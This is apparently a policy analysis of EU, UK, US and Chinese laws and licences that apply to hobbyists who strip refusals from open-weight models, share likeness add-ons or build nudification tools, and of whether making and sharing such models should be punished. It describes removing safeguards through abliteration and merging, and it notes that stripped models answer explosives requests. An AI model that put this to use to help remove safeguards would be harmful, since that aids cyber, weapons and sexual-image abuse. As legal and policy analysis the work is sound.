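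## Which laws reach the people who modify models

Most AI laws bind companies, and most criminal laws punish what someone does with a tool, so a hobbyist who removes a text model's refusals and publishes the result often breaks no law. But publishing an add-on for making sexual images of a real person may be an offence in Britain, even if nobody downloads it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

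The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer. The provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid some of these duties if they publish enough information about it.

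Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of the new version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The European Commission (2025) set that threshold in guidelines, and it was still in the FAQ in April 2026. Because it isn't in the Act itself, the Commission can change it without new legislation, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

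Hardly any hobbyist will come near the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 10 million:

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold: 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

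The threshold is 500,000 times the amount of computation used in the fine-tune. A single data-centre processor doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the fine-tune in 20 minutes but would take 19 years to reach the threshold.

Modifiers who don't know how much computing went into training the original model, and can't estimate it, use a fixed figure instead. The law firm Freshfields gives this figure as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 70,000 times what the example fine-tune used.

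Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the amount of computing as a proxy for that, but it is a poor measure of changes to a model's refusals. Abliteration, merging and quantising involve no training, so they use very little computing. A hobbyist could remove the refusals from the most dangerous open-weight model without taking on any of a provider's duties. But a threshold low enough to cover that hobbyist would also impose paperwork on thousands of people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

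### The EU ban on nudification systems

The AI Act's newest bans apply regardless of how much computing power someone used. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, prohibits AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

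A provider can break the rules by supplying a system intended for making such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces it "without requiring significant technical modification". An image-editing page that undresses people on a plain request could fall into the second category even if its maker never mentioned nudity.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a free add-on file. The Act covers free supply as well as sales, and its general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. But the supply has to be part of a commercial activity, and an unpaid hobbyist can argue that theirs isn't.

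The larger obstacle is that the ban applies only to AI systems. The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface, and a LoRA isn't a complete model. A LoRA file of someone's likeness therefore probably falls outside the ban when shared on its own, but someone who loads it into a working web page has supplied a system.

The file could still create duties for other people. If loading a small add-on isn't a "significant technical modification", the provider of the image system that runs it may have to guard against such files. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators' published reasons, list refusal training, output filters and cleaning the training data among the possible safeguards. Under the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction also depends on how the provider distributes the system, such as by open-source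 release.

That addresses part of a warning in AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published in April while legislators were still negotiating. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, wanted protection for open-source providers who take reasonable precautions but whose systems other people misuse. The final text offers this in principle, but providers can't yet know which precautions will be enough. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final guidelines could settle how the rules apply to add-on files.

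The ban also applies to users only if they are "deployers", a term the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban more broadly, as targeting users who create such images as well as companies. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home therefore seems to be outside the ban, which leaves that case to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive, which member states have until June 2027 to put into their own law, requires them to punish people who make sexual deepfakes and then publish them, but it doesn't require them to punish private creation.

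National authorities and the Commission's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Victims can also complain or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. Those are sensible places to look for commercial nudify apps, but the Commission did not ask any of the model hosts or forums through which likeness files mainly circulate.

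### Britain's offences for tools and users

British law covers the add-on file itself, even if nobody has used it to make an image. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes a "thing" for generating fake intimate images, alters one for that purpose, or provides or offers one to other people commits a crime. A "thing" includes "information in electronic form", which plainly covers an add-on. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

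The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant supplied the thing for that use. A likeness add-on labelled for a pornographic base model would easily meet this standard. One called "test model" might not, unless prosecutors could show that the uploader had announced it on a deepfake forum. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images has a defence, which should protect the developer of a general image model with working filters. An anonymous uploader would struggle to use this defence, because nobody can supervise a file after people download it.

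A hosting company doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A clear complaint therefore gives a host a strong reason to remove the file, even when nobody can identify the uploader. The offence also covers acts abroad by UK nationals and by organisations formed under UK law, but an uploader of another nationality who stays abroad faces much less legal risk. In October, the Home Office issued guidance to police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

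Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a stricter offence for tools that generate child abuse images. It covers possessing such tools as well as making and supplying them, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. As of July 2026, the official text marked the section as not yet in force. Making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Online Safety* that one aim of the offence is to deal with models that people have optimised for producing such images. The offence for adult images doesn't cover possession, although the firm's summary lists it under both offences, so someone who only keeps a nudification add-on on their own computer doesn't commit the adult-image offence.

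A separate offence applies to users. According to the guide *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Parliament passed this law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the controversy over sexualised images from Grok, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). The people who posted requests on the 4chan board would commit this offence if they were in England or Wales, even if nobody answered.

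### What American law covers

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Neither rule covers a likeness add-on, because the file contains no image. Someone who finds an add-on of herself on Hugging Face can't use the 48-hour procedure to remove it, but she could use it for every intimate image that people make with the add-on and post on a site the law covers.

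Transformer reported in June that neither the United States nor Britain explicitly banned distributing such tools. Britain's ban took effect later that month, but the United States has no equivalent federal ban. Some states go further. Tennessee, for example, made it a crime in 2025 to possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to generate child abuse material.

Outside sexual imagery, the relevant laws are older and mostly apply to what people do with a model. Breaking into a computer, defrauding someone or planning a terrorist attack is a crime whether the offender used a stripped model, an ordinary one or none at all. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the model made any difference, which makes these cases much easier than assessing marginal risk.

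Some of these laws also reach suppliers, depending on what they believe or intend. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who supplies a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, and its Fraud Act has a similar rule for tools of fraud. American federal law forbids distributing instructions for explosives intending that someone use them in a violent crime. A hobbyist who advertises a stripped model for unauthorised attacks could therefore already face prosecution in Britain. It is much harder to apply these laws to a producer who offers a stripped model for general use. If thousands of people download the model, the producer might well expect somebody to misuse it, but the author of any popular security tool might expect the same.

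### Laws written for large developers

The best-known American AI safety laws don't cover hobbyists. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold for its requirements to publish frameworks and report serious incidents.

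The threshold in California's SB 53 is about 200 million times the computing used for the example fine-tune, and about 140 times that used to train the original 8-billion-weight model. Stripping the safeguards from a model that did cross the threshold wouldn't make a hobbyist a frontier developer either, because the law counts only people who themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing.

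The thresholds are deliberate, since these laws aim at catastrophic risks from the most capable systems, and a duty to publish a corporate safety framework would make little sense for an amateur. But the laws leave a gap when someone removes the safeguards from a covered open-weight model, because nobody has duties under them for the modified version, including the original developer.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, along with classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order binds the agencies, but developers can decline to take part, and it creates no duties for people who modify models after release.

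China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, could affect hobbyists indirectly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt, so nobody would have to delete a Qwen model they had downloaded. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Almost half of recently uploaded stripped models were built on Chinese models, so if Beijing used licensing to hold back strong new ones, hobbyists everywhere would have fewer models to modify.

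### Licences

A licence can bind a modifier whom no AI law covers, because it sets the conditions for using the weights. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires people who share modified versions to pass on its terms, including the limits on use. Many other developers impose almost no conditions. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba uses Apache for much of the Qwen family. Both licences allow modification for any purpose, so a hobbyist who removes the safeguards from one of these models and keeps the required notices doesn't break its licence.

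Developers seldom enforce the stricter terms. In March 2023 Meta used copyright notices to get links to the leaked LLaMA weights removed from some websites, but copies were already on file-sharing networks. Unlike a lawsuit, such a notice doesn't require the developer to know who the uploader is. However, it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process sets them and copyright in the United States requires a human author. Developers also have little commercial reason to pursue the amateurs who make their models popular.

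### Whether to punish making and sharing

The main dispute is whether the law should punish only people who do harm with stripped models, or also people who make and share them. The case for punishing distribution depends on five premises:

1. Stripped models lead to serious harm that wouldn't otherwise happen.
2. Punishing harmful use doesn't deter enough of it.
3. Legislators can define a stripped model without catching ordinary ones.
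4. A ban would make stripped models noticeably harder to get.
5. The harm prevented would outweigh the cost to speech, research and privacy.

The evidence of serious harm is far stronger for image models than for text models. Add-ons that reproduce a real person's likeness and custom models that generate child abuse images have identifiable victims. For text models, no public case shows that removing refusals changed the outcome of a crime, and GLM-5.3 hardly needed its refusals removed to help with cyber attacks. Explosives are the most worrying exception, because ordinary models usually refuse those requests and models without refusals comply. Someone who thinks even one such attack would be intolerable may reasonably want to act before there is a proven case, but they should accept that they are relying on capability tests.

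Police usually learn of misuse on a home computer only after the harm. A fraudster may still be punished then, but the threat of punishment won't deter someone who expects to die in an attack. Supporters of use-only laws can answer that such laws can apply before an attack. Britain, for example, already criminalises preparing a terrorist act and collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The police still have to find the person first, but a law against publishing models wouldn't help them do that.

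For text models, the weakest premise is that a law can define a stripped model. It could do so by how the maker changed the model, by how the model behaves or by its purpose. A definition based on the change would allow the original GLM-5.3, which rarely refuses, but ban a stripped small model that knows far less. A definition based on behaviour would depend heavily on the test, since rewording a request can greatly change how often a model complies. People who weakened refusals by accident could also break such a law without knowing it.

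Purpose is a more workable criterion, and existing laws on hacking tools and explosives already rely on it. However, a producer can avoid stating a purpose. The British test of what a reasonable person would think addresses this problem for likeness files whose purpose is obvious. It is less helpful for a general text model without refusals, which has many innocent uses.

A ban could be useful even if it didn't stop everyone. Many of the original stripped models come from a few accounts, and some of the owners would presumably stop if they risked prison. The large hosts would also comply, and many casual users would give up. But a determined person needs only one surviving copy, or the software to make another. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case platforms took down abliterated models. Banning such tools as well would mean restricting small programs that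 are easy to copy and already on many people's computers.

In the United States, a ban on distribution would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned what the program did and not what it expressed. A tool that removes a model's refusals seems similar to that program. The weights may have a weaker claim to protection, since nobody writes them or can read them, but the higher courts haven't decided this.

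The objection becomes stronger if the law requires particular refusals. Some Chinese models decline political requests that are legal elsewhere, and a general ban on removing refusals would make it illegal for an American to remove those. To avoid this, legislators would have to list the subjects on which a model must refuse, and the government would be deciding which questions software may answer. A short list confined to subjects like explosives and child abuse would be easier to defend than a rule about "harmful" content.

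European legislators faced the same objection to the nudification ban. In the recitals, they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but call it justified, partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows those made with their consent. It is hard to see how a ban on stripped text models could be as narrow.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has given more attention to deepfakes than to text models with their safeguards removed. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in 2025, would make it unlawful to distribute a product or service designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people. This description fits add-ons that make a model reproduce a real person's likeness quite well. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them, but it would be of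 little use against an uploader nobody can identify.

A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have had a much broader effect on hobbyists. It proposed to ban imports of AI technology from China, and critics pointed out that this could make it a crime for people to download a DeepSeek model, whatever they planned to do with it.

In late April 2026, members of the House attended a demonstration of abliterated models by NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre. Representative Andy Ogles afterwards described such software as being on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get the models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary websites. A law aimed at illicit sellers would therefore miss the sites that supply most people.

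### Who gets a research exemption

If a law bans making or possessing a kind of model, researchers who study it need an exemption. Under Britain's offence on child abuse image generators, ministers can permit relevant organisations to possess these tools, for example to test what they can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. This suits an established charity or laboratory. An independent researcher without permission could use the defence that the work was meant to prevent crime, but would have to prove it after being charged. Allowing only a short list of approved organisations seems reasonable for material this harmful.

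The EU's recitals also allow people to test whether a system complies with the child abuse ban, where national law provides a defence. The recitals contain no similar passage for images of adults, but testers have less need of one because they can use a picture of a person who doesn't exist, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did, or of someone who has agreed to it.

An approved list would do much more damage if it applied to text models stripped of their safeguards. Like vetted access, it would tend to exclude amateurs. An exemption for anyone with a research purpose would cover amateurs, but it would also give every producer an easy excuse.

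Legislators could avoid much of this problem by restricting only public release and allowing people to modify and keep models privately. Arditi's team could have run its experiments under such a rule, but Han and Takahashi could not have tested stripped models made by strangers unless the makers had a legal way to hand them over. Small security teams that can't strip a model themselves would also be worse off.

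### Whom each law reaches

The last column gives the prospects of enforcing each law against someone who is anonymous and abroad.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Anonymous person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers; modifiers only above the threshold | Using over a third of the original training computing | Almost never arises for hobbyists |
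| EU nudification and child abuse bans | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Fines unlikely; pressure on platforms possible |
| EU directive on violence against women | People who make and publish sexual deepfakes | Publication | Only if police identify them |
| UK offence, intimate image tools | Makers, modifiers and suppliers; hosts that knowingly keep a file | Supplying a thing that a reasonable person would think is for this use | UK nationals if identified; otherwise through the host |
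| UK offence, child abuse image tools (not in force in July 2026) | The same people, and anyone who possesses the tool | Making, possessing or supplying it | As above |
| UK offence, creating or requesting fake intimate images | Users | Creating or requesting an image without consent | Unlikely |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish images; platforms | Publication; a removal request | Platforms can remove images without knowing who posted them |
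| Hacking, fraud and terrorism laws | Users; some suppliers with guilty knowledge or intent | The crime or preparation for it | Needs identification and usually extradition |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers | Training computing and revenue | Doesn't apply to hobbyists |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | Release of a highly capable model | Doesn't apply to hobbyists |
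| China's draft export controls | Exporters of listed technology | Export, with an exemption for what is already public | Affects hobbyists only through the supply of new models |
| Licence terms | People who use or share the weights | Breaking a condition, if there is one | Notices to hosts; lawsuits unlikely |
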